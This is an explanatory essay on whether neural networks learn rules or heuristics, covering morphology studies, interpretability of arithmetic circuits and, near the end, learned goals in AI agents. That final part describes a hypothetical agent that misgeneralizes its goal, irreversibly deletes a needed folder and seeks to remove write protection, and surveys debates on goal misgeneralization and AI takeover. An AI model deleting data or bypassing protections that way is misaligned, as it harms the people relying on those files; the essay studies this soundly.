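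They reasoned that a rule treats all its cases alike. If GPT-J added -ness to every adjective in -ish by rule, it would not need to store the resulting nouns, and their frequency should make no difference. But GPT-J's preference for the noun it had seen was stronger when that noun was common. This held for all ten classes of adjective in this part of the study and for every prompt. The effect was smallest in the most regular classes and grew as competition between -ity and -ness increased. The researchers conclude that the results refute the use of rules in this domain and that regular behaviour is just one end of a scale on which all words are subject to analogy.

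The frequency effect shows that GPT-J retains information about individual regular nouns, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which rules replace memory. But it doesn't show how GPT-J forms nouns it has never seen. The researchers mention at the start of the paper that a language model might memorize examples but generalize only by rules. Such a model would also prefer common nouns more strongly, because both a rule and a memory would support them. Rules and analogy made identical predictions for the invented words in the regular classes, where memory could not help.

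A rule learner could also produce the graded effect. Albright and Hayes's rules carry confidence scores, so a learner that combined them with a memory could give -ness a very high score after -ish and -ity a lower one after -ive. Remembering a particular noun would then make less difference where the rule's score was already high, which is the pattern Hofmann and colleagues found. Their results are good evidence against rules whose products never enter memory, and some evidence against one particular rule learner in the variable classes, but "refute" is too strong for rules in general.

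Some of GPT-J's answers fit neither account. It chose -ness for about one in ten of the invented adjectives in -able, for which both models always predicted -ity. With one prompt it also produced "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although the researchers found no noun in -ishity in the training text. In a preprint with the same title, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) suggest that GPT-J can't completely ignore the earlier part of a word, even when only the suffix matters. A rule learner would use only the suffix in such cases.

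### From GPT-J to people and newer models

The researchers also had 22 native speakers choose between -ity and -ness for the invented adjectives. The analogy model based on types matched the majority choice most often, for 76% of the adjectives in -ive and 64% of those in -ous. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, a larger and later model, for only 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalize from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while language models give too much weight to words that occur often.

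This may be right, but the human majority is an unreliable standard for the variable classes. Each adjective received only 11 judgements, and people hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For many adjectives, one more participant could have changed the majority.

A second comparison has a different weakness. People find a rare word like "precancellation" more familiar than its frequency would suggest, apparently because they recognize its parts. The researchers compared about 1,000 such words with 1,800 rare words that have no recognizable parts, and GPT-J gave the first group no higher probability. But training pushes a language model to match how often words occur, so a low probability for a rare word is a correct prediction and doesn't show that the model missed the word's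 structure.

The evidence about models newer than GPT-J is thin. The University of Oxford's press release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, names ChatGPT in its title, but the detailed tests all used GPT-J. The researchers could obtain only GPT-4's choices, not its probabilities, and had to compare those choices with models fitted to GPT-J's training text. Analogy based on tokens again came closest for the variable classes, but it beat the rule learner based on tokens by just one adjective in 50 for -ive and two for -ous. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-J or GPT-4, and it is not known whether they form nouns in the same way.

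### Which comes first, the class or the verb?

Researchers can also look for rules by checking the order in which a model learns things. A learner that first stores individual words and only later notices what they share should know single verbs before verb classes, while one that forms general categories early should know the classes first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this with copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that other researchers had saved at 450 points during training.

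Jian and Manning compared verbs like "give" and "sell" with verbs of motion like "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but the next word usually names a person or organization after "give" and a place after "go". For each verb, they collected real sentences, cut them off after "to the", and averaged the model's predictions for the next word. They then measured how far apart the predictions for any two verbs were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69 (nothing in common).

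They took GPT-2 to have begun learning the classes when its predictions for a verb were consistently closer to those for the verb's own class than to those for the other class. They took it to have begun learning individual verbs when the distances between verbs of the same class started to rise. By these measures, GPT-2 began to learn the classes about 50 training steps before it began to learn individual verbs. In a second comparison, between verbs like "speak" and "meet" and verbs like "spray" and "load", it began to learn both at the same time.

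To see what a learner without abstraction would do, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counted which words occurred near each verb. In this baseline, verbs of the same class moved apart before the classes became distinct. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 learns general categories before the details of individual verbs.

### How a memorizer can seem to learn classes first

In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) showed that a learner with no categories can produce the same order. They simulated memorizers that keep a separate record for each verb and never apply what they learn about one verb to another. The simulated verbs formed two classes, of 35 and 36 verbs, in a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 words that were especially likely to follow it. It shared some with all other verbs and some only with its own class, and most of the rest were unique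 to it.

The simplest memorizer starts by treating every next word as equally likely and moves smoothly towards the verb's true pattern:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true pattern

where α rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. In 5,400 runs with different settings and seeds, the classes appeared first in 85%, individual verbs in 12%, and at least one of the two signs never appeared in the remaining 3%.

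The cause is that the sign for classes is relative and the sign for individual verbs is absolute. The first depends only on whether distances between classes are larger than distances within them. For the second, Houghton and Kapatsinski required the average distance within a class to exceed 0.01, a margin that Jian and Manning had used in another part of their study. Suppose that, early in training, the memorizer has learned a little about each verb and nothing else, and that two verbs of the same class are typically 0.002 apart and two verbs of different classes 0.004. The relative test already detects the classes, but the distance within a class is only a fifth of what the absolute test requires. Some such threshold is hard to avoid, because a rise has to reach a certain size before anyone can detect it.

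This first memorizer is artificial, since it moves towards the right pattern without ever being misled by a particular sentence. The second one learns from individual words. After n words, it estimates the probability that word t follows a verb as

P(t) = (count(t) + k) / (n + kV)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The constant k acts like k imaginary sightings of every word, so a larger k makes the learner more cautious.

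Suppose it has seen one word after "give" and a different one after "sell". With k = 0.01, each word rises to a probability of 9%, and the two verbs are already 0.059 apart, far above the threshold. With k = 1, each word rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the distance is 0.0002. The cautious learner therefore has time to learn which words a whole class shares before the differences between its verbs pass the threshold.

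The simulations confirmed this. With k at 0.1 or less, individual verbs came first in about 98% to 99% of runs. At 0.5 the two orders were equally common, and at 1 the classes came first in 70% of runs and individual verbs in 17%. The learner was a pure memorizer in every run. Jian and Manning's baseline used the same formula with k = 0.5, so its result applies to that choice of k and not to memorizers in general. The value of k at which the order changes also depends on the data. When some verbs were much more common than others, as in real text, the order changed at a k of about 3 to 5.

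Houghton and Kapatsinski used artificial verbs and tested only whether the order of the two signs can identify a learner that abstracts. It can't, because a sufficiently cautious memorizer produces the same order. They don't claim that GPT-2 is a memorizer, and these results don't show that it is.

This objection applies less to another of Jian and Manning's results. In a relative clause such as "the person that they sold the land to", no noun follows "to", because "the person" already fills that role. GPT-2 began to learn this after about 950 steps for verbs like "speak" and about 1,900 for verbs like "give". The researchers used the same absolute test for both groups, so a mismatch between tests cannot explain the gap. GPT-2 apparently did not learn one relative-clause rule for all verbs at once. It may have learned narrower patterns for groups of verbs, although Jian and Manning note that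 differences in frequency can also affect the order of learning.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether a network's knowledge of classes can be separated from its knowledge of individual verbs. Part of what a learner knows about "give" is that words for people and organizations tend to follow it, and "give" shares this pattern with "sell". A network that stores knowledge of a verb and its class in the same weights may have no separate record of the class. This is a fair reason not to treat the two signs as two kinds of knowledge, but learners can still differ in how they handle a new word.

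An invented verb could reveal such a difference. Suppose we give GPT-2 the sentence "She daxed him a book" and then have it continue "He daxed the money to the". A memorizer with a separate record for each verb has never seen "dax" before "to the", so it has no basis for predicting a person rather than a place. A learner that has put "dax" in the same class as "give" has that basis, and so does one that compares "dax" with similar stored verbs. Telling these two learners apart would require verbs whose nearest neighbours behave differently from the rest of their class.

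## Evidence from inside networks

Tests with invented words measure only a learner's answers, so two learners can pass all of them while working in different ways. With an artificial network, researchers can also record the activity of every unit and change it while the network is producing an answer.

### Reading and altering activity

Each layer of a network produces long lists of numbers called activations. To read them, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations alone. If a probe can predict whether a column in an addition problem requires a carry, the activations contain information about the carry.

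A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. When a model adds 47 and 38, its activations have to represent the digits 7 and 8 somewhere. A probe that reads both digits can compute whether their sum exceeds nine, even if the model never does.

Researchers therefore also alter the activations and see how the answer changes. They can knock out some units by setting them to zero or to their average, replace their activity with activity recorded from another input (patching), or strengthen a pattern of activity (steering). If the answer changes exactly as a proposed mechanism predicts, the pattern is unlikely to be a by-product. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when a text or picture refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced the pattern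 to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, the model answered that it was the bridge.

Probes can read a value from a network's activity even when attempts to alter that value fail. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read carries from two versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model. Dalton also took 64 pairs of additions that differed in whether one column received a carry. Swapping the carry should have changed only one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap produced the predicted answer for one pair in the earlier version of the model and eight in the final version. Patching whole activations at one layer, on 64 other pairs, never produced the predicted answer.

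The model may not use the carry that the probes found. But Dalton notes that it could also store the carry in a form these methods can't isolate or a place they didn't target. A failed alteration is therefore only weak evidence against a mechanism, even though a successful one is good evidence for it.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got all the training pairs right but still did badly on the rest, as if they had only memorized. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

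By studying the weights of one network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles at once, and the angle between one number and the next is different on each. A candidate answer c then gets a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and the sum runs over the five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer every cosine is 1, so the score is 5 if all the circles count equally. For an answer that is off by one, the first circle still gives 0.71, but the other four give negative values and the total is about −2. Several circles together therefore separate the correct answer from its neighbours much better than one circle could.

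Altering the network confirmed this account. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. The procedure fits the definition of a rule well because one short calculation handles every pair, including those the network never saw in training. However, the network has no input for 113 or 500, so the experiment could not test whether the procedure extends to larger numbers.

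The procedure also began to form long before it showed in the network's answers. When the researchers restricted the network to the five circles, its performance started to improve after about 1,400 passes, but its unrestricted answers to new pairs stayed poor until about 9,400. Between those points, the network contained both a memory of the training pairs and a growing general procedure. A penalty on large weights then removed the memory. Anyone judging the network by its answers at 9,000 passes would have mistaken it for a memorizer. The same kind of penalty led one of Abudy and colleagues' networks away from a compact solution, so such penalties don't favour rules in every task.

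In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some average the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add to 6, so the direction of the midpoint indicates the answer.

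The researchers call this method Pizza and the earlier one Clock. Pizza fails for numbers that lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the face. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when the researchers kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights can determine which method it learns, and some networks learn several versions in parallel.

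It is debatable whether Clock and Pizza are two rules or one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that they use different intermediate steps to compute the same function, which takes two points on a circle to the point for their sum. But in a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, support for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. So knowing that a network has learned "the rule for modular addition" is not enough to predict which sums it will get wrong if something disturbs it.

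### Arithmetic with many narrow cues

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, do it with something that looks much more like a list of heuristics than a rule. The study used problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. About 200 neurons in each later layer, 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to produce the correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, a particular remainder or a pattern of digits. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

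A few cues of this kind can determine an answer. If a number lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 158. Each of the model's cues adds a little support to the numbers that fit it, rather than ruling out the others as these three do, and the number with the most support becomes the answer.

The researchers tested whether the model relies on these cues by knocking out all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy on the affected problems didn't fall further because several other heuristics support the same answer.

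The researchers also looked for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced. They tested copies of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training. From the first copy that was good at arithmetic onward, knocking out 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem left almost no correct answers. The heuristics developed gradually, with no sign of the sudden change seen in modular addition.

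On the problems Llama3-8B got wrong, more heuristic neurons applied on average than on those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. Such failures are hard to predict from the problem alone because they depend on how strongly many neurons respond.

Calling these neurons heuristics describes what they contribute to the answer but leaves the earlier computation largely unexplained. A neuron that is active when the answer lies between 150 and 180 must already receive input that depends on both numbers in the right way. The researchers note two other limits. They defined the types of heuristic themselves, and the models they studied treat a number such as 226 as one unit of text. A model that receives each digit separately could more easily learn the column method taught in schools.

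Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, July 2026). They gave three Llama models the same calculations in digits, as word problems and as Python code, and found that many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. In addition and subtraction, a few hundred of these shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all the support for correct answers when the researchers neutralized all the other neurons in the later layers. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly destroyed that support. A cue about the range of an answer therefore seems to work for word problems as well as for digits, which makes the list of heuristics more abstract than its narrow cues suggest.

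Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that most failures come from a shared mechanism in the wrong state, not from a separate mechanism for each format. But these neurons help produce the answer at the last step, so copying their activity may supply the correct answer without revealing why the model failed. The shared neurons' roles also varied between formats. On average, only 30.6% of them fell into exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, although the families overlapped considerably.

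One model seems to handle the carries in long additions with neither narrow cues nor an exact rule. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, add three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to estimate each carry from all the columns further right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for instance, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the hundreds column receives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole part, 1.

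The model's activity varied smoothly with the unrounded amount, and its errors clustered where that amount was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the amount with some noise and then rounds down. If the true amount is 1.99, a slight overestimate makes the carry 2 instead of 1, so the digit is one too high. This mechanism would apply to any combination of digits, but it would not be reliable. Much of the evidence for it comes from reading the model's activity, though the researchers also used their readings to detect and correct some of its errors. Probes could often find the correct digit in the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one.

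### Building a rule out of heuristics

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that each neuron that performs modular addition is active only for a limited set of answers, roughly like the numbers that share a remainder. In this respect, the neurons resemble the cues in Llama3-8B. Thirteen numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only one of them, 10, also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that two such remainders determine any number in this range, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and their product is 91. McCracken and colleagues argue that both Clock and Pizza networks use an approximate version of this method.

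He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how unreliable parts can produce an exact answer. They trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, and it adds every pair correctly. No single neuron performs the addition, because each supports some wrong answers as well as the correct one. Training spreads the neurons evenly around each circle, and the researchers prove that with such an arrangement the support for wrong answers largely cancels out when the network sums the neurons' contributions.

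A rule can therefore consist of heuristics, and it differs from a mere list of them in how the parts fit together. For modular addition, a short formula describes what nearly every neuron does, and the neurons jointly cover every possible case. Nobody has found such a formula for the cues in Llama3-8B, and their combined support is sometimes too weak to produce the correct answer. Finding narrow cues inside a network therefore does not show that it lacks a rule. Researchers also need to check whether a single short description accounts for the cues and predicts how they will combine on new cases.

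Modular addition is unusually well suited to heuristics because its inputs come from a small, fixed set that heuristics can cover completely. It therefore gives little support to the much broader view that heuristics could suffice for general intelligence. Beckmann and Queloz argue that compact procedures and shallow heuristics exist side by side in the same large model, so how a model subtracts is weak evidence of how it performs other tasks.

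### One direction for "a" and "an"

The same methods can be applied to questions like the one that began the debate over inflection. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, which spelling doesn't always indicate, as in "an hour" and "a university". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examines how three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families choose between "a" and "an". These models represent each word or piece of a word as an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training.

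Kim and Lee trained a probe to predict from a word's embedding whether the word takes "a" or "an". They trained it on about 9,000 to 10,000 ordinary words per model, such as "banana" and "apple", for which the first letter gives the right answer. They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", for which the first letter gives the wrong answer. The probe got all 41 exceptions right in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. It used a single direction in embedding space, which means one weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. After they removed that direction, a new probe did no better than chance on the ordinary words.

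To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee invented 500 tokens with embeddings similar to those of real words, and varied only their position along the direction. They asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." with an invented token as the noun. The Chinese doesn't indicate which article to use. As a token moved from the consonant end of the direction to the vowel end, all three models shifted from "a" to "an".

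A model has to write the article before the noun, so Kim and Lee also looked for signs that it anticipates the noun. They found a forecast of the next word in the activations and shifted it along the same direction. At the most effective layer, this reversed 84% to 90% of the articles, depending on the model. Other models showed similar shifts for invented tokens in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

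The models' behaviour fits the definition of a rule, because one property of a word determines the article whatever else the word resembles. Kim and Lee call this "rule-like generalization" but specify that the term describes only behaviour. They do not claim that the models encode or apply a symbolic rule, meaning an explicit general statement like those in a grammar book.

The direction may also encode only whether a word takes "an", rather than how it sounds. The researchers labelled words by the articles that Wikipedia writers put before them. Phrases like "an hour" probably appeared many times in the training data, so the models could have learned each word's article separately. Another of Kim and Lee's results fits this reading. When they asked the models directly whether an invented noun begins with a vowel sound, moving the noun along the direction had only a weak and inconsistent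 effect.

The experiment with invented tokens also leaves out part of Berko's test. A child who hears "wug" has to notice how the word ends before choosing a plural, whereas here the experimenters set the relevant property. The experiment therefore shows how the models use the property but not whether they can work it out for a new word. The models may have learned both a list that stores a separate tag for each known word and a general rule that turns any tag into an article.

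### Same accuracy, different circuits

Researchers often summarize a mechanism by its circuit, a small set of components that is enough to carry out a task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how much a network's accuracy reveals about its circuit. They used six-digit strings to train thirty small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, on parity, the odd-or-even task that Shaw and colleagues also used. All thirty reached 100% accuracy.

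The researchers then had a network process the first three digits of one string, replaced the activity of some units with activity from another string, and had the network process the remaining digits. For example, the network might have processed 110, which has an even number of 1s, and the replacement activity might come from 100, which has an odd number. If the remaining digits are 010, the answer should change from odd to even. The circuit size is the smallest number of units for which the replacement works more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four.

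These thirty networks gave the same correct answers but differed internally, whereas Corkery and colleagues found that networks with different random seeds gave different answers for made-up verbs. Three language models from one family also differed internally. All three recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two attention heads (components that move information between words) to do this, and the other two each needed three.

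Circuit size is weak evidence of whether a network has learned a rule or a list. A network can store a single fact, such as "odd so far", in two units or four and update it by the same rule. A list can also be compact. There are only eight strings of three binary digits, so a network could remember which one it had read and look up the answer, and it would pass the replacement test too. A large number of neurons doesn't indicate a list either. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer each contributed to one of the five circles, and together they carried out one short procedure. The measured size also depends on the threshold for counting a set of units as a circuit, because a set that works 92% of the time counts at 90% but not at 95%.

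He and colleagues also worked out when a finite number of experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism. Their answer depends on the information distance D\*, which measures how much an average trial reveals about the difference between the actual mechanism and the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D\* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is greater than zero, the average number of trials n must satisfy

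n ≥ ln(1/α) / D\*

where α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim. With a 5% risk and a distance of 0.1, at least 30 trials are necessary.

How far apart two hypotheses' predictions are depends on what the experimenter can observe. He and colleagues constructed two systems with identical inputs and outputs, only one of which contained feedback loops. Testing their answers could never tell them apart, but recording one internal unit did so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Claims about circuit size also require many more trials when the circuit's success rate is close to the threshold. Showing that a set of units works more than 90% of the time takes roughly four times as many trials if its true rate is 91% as it does if the rate is 92%.

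In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers established 220 of 223 such claims, most of them stating that a certain number of attention heads was enough. Finding one set of heads that works is enough to prove a claim of this kind. Showing that no smaller set would work takes many more trials, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials.

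The claim that a network "has learned a rule" is not yet precise enough for this method. To calculate a distance, researchers would first have to specify which mechanisms count as lists, and the networks that perform modular addition show how hard that is. They could more easily test a narrower claim, such as that one direction determines the article for every noun in a model's vocabulary. A single noun that reliably took the wrong article would disprove that claim.

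## Arguments about what rules and heuristics imply for learned goals

An AI system that acts on its own may also have learned a rule, a list of heuristics or a default with exceptions, and whichever it learned determines what it pursues. Researchers often argue about learned goals from general principles and invented cases. Their arguments are easier to compare once we work out what each hypothesis predicts for the same unfamiliar situation.

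### One agent and one unfamiliar folder

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to free up storage space on its computers. The agent gains a point for every gigabyte it deletes and loses a thousand points for every complaint that arrives within a week. Most of the old files it finds are junk. The exceptions are payroll records, which come up hundreds of times, and patent files, which come up three times. Staff complain within days if the agent deletes either. By the end of training, complaints have almost stopped.

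The agent then finds a large folder named "tmp_backup", which nobody has opened for two years. It holds the only copy of sound recordings that a research group will need next spring, so the company would want the agent to keep it.

If the agent has learned the intended goal of freeing space without destroying anything people will need, it looks for another copy of the folder, finds none and leaves the folder alone. But it may have learned to free any space that nobody will miss within a week, a goal that would have scored just as many points in training. It would then delete the folder, along with any other valuable file whose loss takes more than a week to notice. These errors are systematic, and the agent makes them competently. For example, if the folder is write-protected, the agent looks for a way to remove the protection.

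An agent with a list of heuristics might have one cue for deleting folders whose names begin with "tmp" and another for keeping sound recordings. The cues conflict when a "tmp" folder contains recordings, and the outcome depends on how the agent settles the conflict, as it did for the invented verb "splive". If the agent follows the stronger cue and the "tmp" cue is stronger, it deletes the folder. If somebody renames the folder "spring_project", only the cue for recordings applies and the agent keeps it. Its errors are patchy and would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't know the cues.

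The third agent deletes whatever nobody has opened for a year, unless it remembers an exception. It reliably keeps payroll records. It has seen patent files only three times, so it may forget that exception and delete them, much as a child who can't recall "went" says "goed". It has no exception for recordings, so it deletes them whatever the folder is called.

All three hypotheses are therefore compatible with the deletion, and only further cases can separate them.

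| Test case | One goal, but the wrong one | List of heuristics | Default with stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recordings, in "tmp_backup" | Deletes them | Deletes them, because the stronger cue wins | Deletes them |
| The recordings, in "spring_project" | Deletes them | Keeps them | Deletes them |
| The recordings, with write protection | Looks for a way to remove the protection | Stops, unless some cue covers protected folders | Tries to delete them; the next step depends on whether the default is itself a goal |
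| Old payroll records | Keeps them | Keeps them if they carry a familiar cue | Keeps them |
| Old patent files | Keeps them, because staff would soon complain | Keeps them only if three examples were enough to form a cue | Often deletes them |
| Payroll records that nobody will check for a month | Deletes them | Keeps them if they carry a familiar cue | Keeps them |

The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses a rat to make a similar distinction between goals and habits. The rat has learned that when a note sounds, it should walk three steps to a lever and press it. If an experimenter then puts it six steps away, a rat with a fixed habit will take three steps and paw the air, while a rat with a goal will walk all six. The essay ascribes goals to a system if it is coherent, meaning that treating its parts as working towards one end helps to predict what it does, and flexible enough to get round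 obstacles. A cactus is coherent but not flexible. Its spines help it survive, but it grows them even in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it.

In the table, renaming the folder tests for coherence, and protecting it tests for flexibility. A system can pass either test in some circumstances and fail it in others, so the three hypotheses overlap. For example, an agent may pursue a flexible goal by default but have a few memorized exceptions.

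### How far shallow patterns can go

In September 2021, AI risk researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky debated online what kind of thinking difficult work requires. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He thought the hardest problems require search, in which a system considers possible actions, predicts and scores their results, and looks for an action with a high score. He expected a system that does this well in one field to be close to doing it in others, just as one that drives red cars well could easily drive blue ones.

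The phrase "long lists of shallow heuristics" comes from a summary of this debate by Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the summary in November 2021. It attributes to Yudkowsky the argument that such lists probably can't produce plans that change the world, because a plan soon fails unless someone foresees obstacles and searches for ways around them. Developers keep selecting systems that achieve more, so they will eventually get general planners. But this selection doesn't determine what the plans aim at, so the result could be a very capable agent with the wrong goal.

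Yudkowsky objected to several details of the summary. He replied that an AI that did better safety research than people would be dangerous because of how powerful its work was, not because of how it did the work. If so, a list of heuristics that achieved as much would be no safer.

In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky also suggested testing for shallow patterns by giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. He was tempted to predict that GPT-3's successor might multiply 27 by 18 but be unable to find the area of a rectangle with those sides, although Codex, a model that writes computer code, had already shown that the two skills are close. Failing such a test is good evidence of a narrow pattern, as it was for McCoy and colleagues' sentences, but passing is weaker evidence of depth because a list of heuristics can include abstract cues.

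Yudkowsky granted that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorizing a huge number of proof patterns and searching very widely. So an AI's success on a famous open problem wouldn't show whether the AI is shallow.

Ngo expected planning ability to come in degrees. An agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason well over that period but lose track of its task after a week, because training had not rewarded a longer memory. Shah similarly expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow, and thought that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If the change were gradual, the storage agent's cue for keeping recordings might broaden into one for keeping anything irreplaceable, and no single step would turn the list of heuristics into a goal. Developers would then have more time to notice a wrong goal as it formed, though they would have to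 know what to look for.

The essay *A central AI alignment problem* presents the guess that a system's abilities will at some point generalize far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. In the verb analogy, the abilities would be like a productive rule and the good behaviour like a set of memorized exceptions. A network could in principle learn such a mixture, since it doesn't have to learn everything in the same form. The analogy doesn't show how likely this is, because that depends on how developers train the system to behave well.

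### Many motivations, tied to context

Alex Turner and other researchers expect training to produce something less unified, a view known as shard theory. They argue that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the kind of situation where it arrived, rather than placing a goal inside the network. Across many situations, this should produce a range of motivations whose influence varies with context. Each of these "shards" may steer flexibly towards an outcome, unlike a simple cue and response. The storage agent might have one shard for seeking out clutter and another for protecting the payroll office, and the second might have no influence unless payroll files are in view. Turner and others have looked for such motivations in agents that run mazes.

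*Two Tales of AI Takeover* also questions whether competent behaviour requires a single fixed goal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to make sure they get to a meeting next Thursday. The assistant sets reminders and picks a sensible hour for the appointment. In another conversation, it investigates a scientific question. It pursues each aim flexibly, and the first extends well beyond the conversation, but it need not pursue any common outcome in both. The essay grants that some constant standard must guide the assistant's choices, such as doing the requested task helpfully and without causing harm. That standard governs how the assistant acts on a request, but doesn't by itself give it an outcome to bring about.

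*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues the opposite. A wrapper-mind is an agent that explicitly represents one goal and pursues only that goal. The essay concedes that heuristics often work as well as explicitly pursuing a goal and are much faster, and that a calculator can do its job without wanting anything. Its argument assumes that training moves the agent between many complex and very different environments. Stored habits would then rarely fit, so an agent that could work out what to do from a fixed goal would have an advantage.

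But such an agent might instead learn to work out what counts as success in each new environment. A system trained on thousands of different games needs to be able to work out how to win an unfamiliar one. It can do that without wanting anything beyond the game, just as animals can eat, mate and guard their young without wanting to spread their genes. Diverse training is therefore a good reason to expect general planning, but a weaker reason to expect one permanent goal.

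### Goals and habits in the same system

A system may also have one broad goal and still act mostly from habit. *Value systematization*, a later essay by Ngo, gives the example of utilitarians, who want to maximize welfare but by default follow narrower aims that usually serve it, rather than calculating the effect of every action. An agent like this would seem to follow a list of heuristics in ordinary situations and a single goal when it stopped to reconsider, so tests that use only routine cases could miss the goal.

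The essay's main proposal is that an agent can come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo calls this value systematization. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as forms of gaining power. A tendency towards simplicity favours this change, and a tendency to preserve existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism, opposes it.

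A broad goal can also become narrower. Suppose an AI has learned to acquire resources in general and is then trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. The narrower goal of acquiring money earns just as much reward there, and may replace the broader one if it is simpler.

Ngo sums up value systematization as "grokking values", after the delayed jump in performance that Nanda and colleagues studied in a network learning modular addition. Unlike modular addition, though, a set of values may have no exact solution to find, and Ngo points out that people seldom try to systematize their tastes in food. The comparison with grokking makes a change from many values to one conceivable, but gives little idea of how often to expect it. If an unfamiliar situation triggers the change, tests in familiar situations will not reveal it beforehand. Ngo compares this to a politician who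 thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

Some researchers in 2024 discussed a more radical view, that networks contain only heuristics and that enough of them together produce everything that looks like reasoning or planning. This may be true in a sense, since neurons that each support some wrong answers can together perform exact modular addition. But without a limit on how many heuristics there are and how they combine, they can reproduce any behaviour, including that of an agent with a single goal, so the view gives no reason to expect one column of the table over another. It would make predictions if it specified, for example, that each heuristic covers few situations and that removing one affects only those situations.

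### Does training favour the simplest goal?

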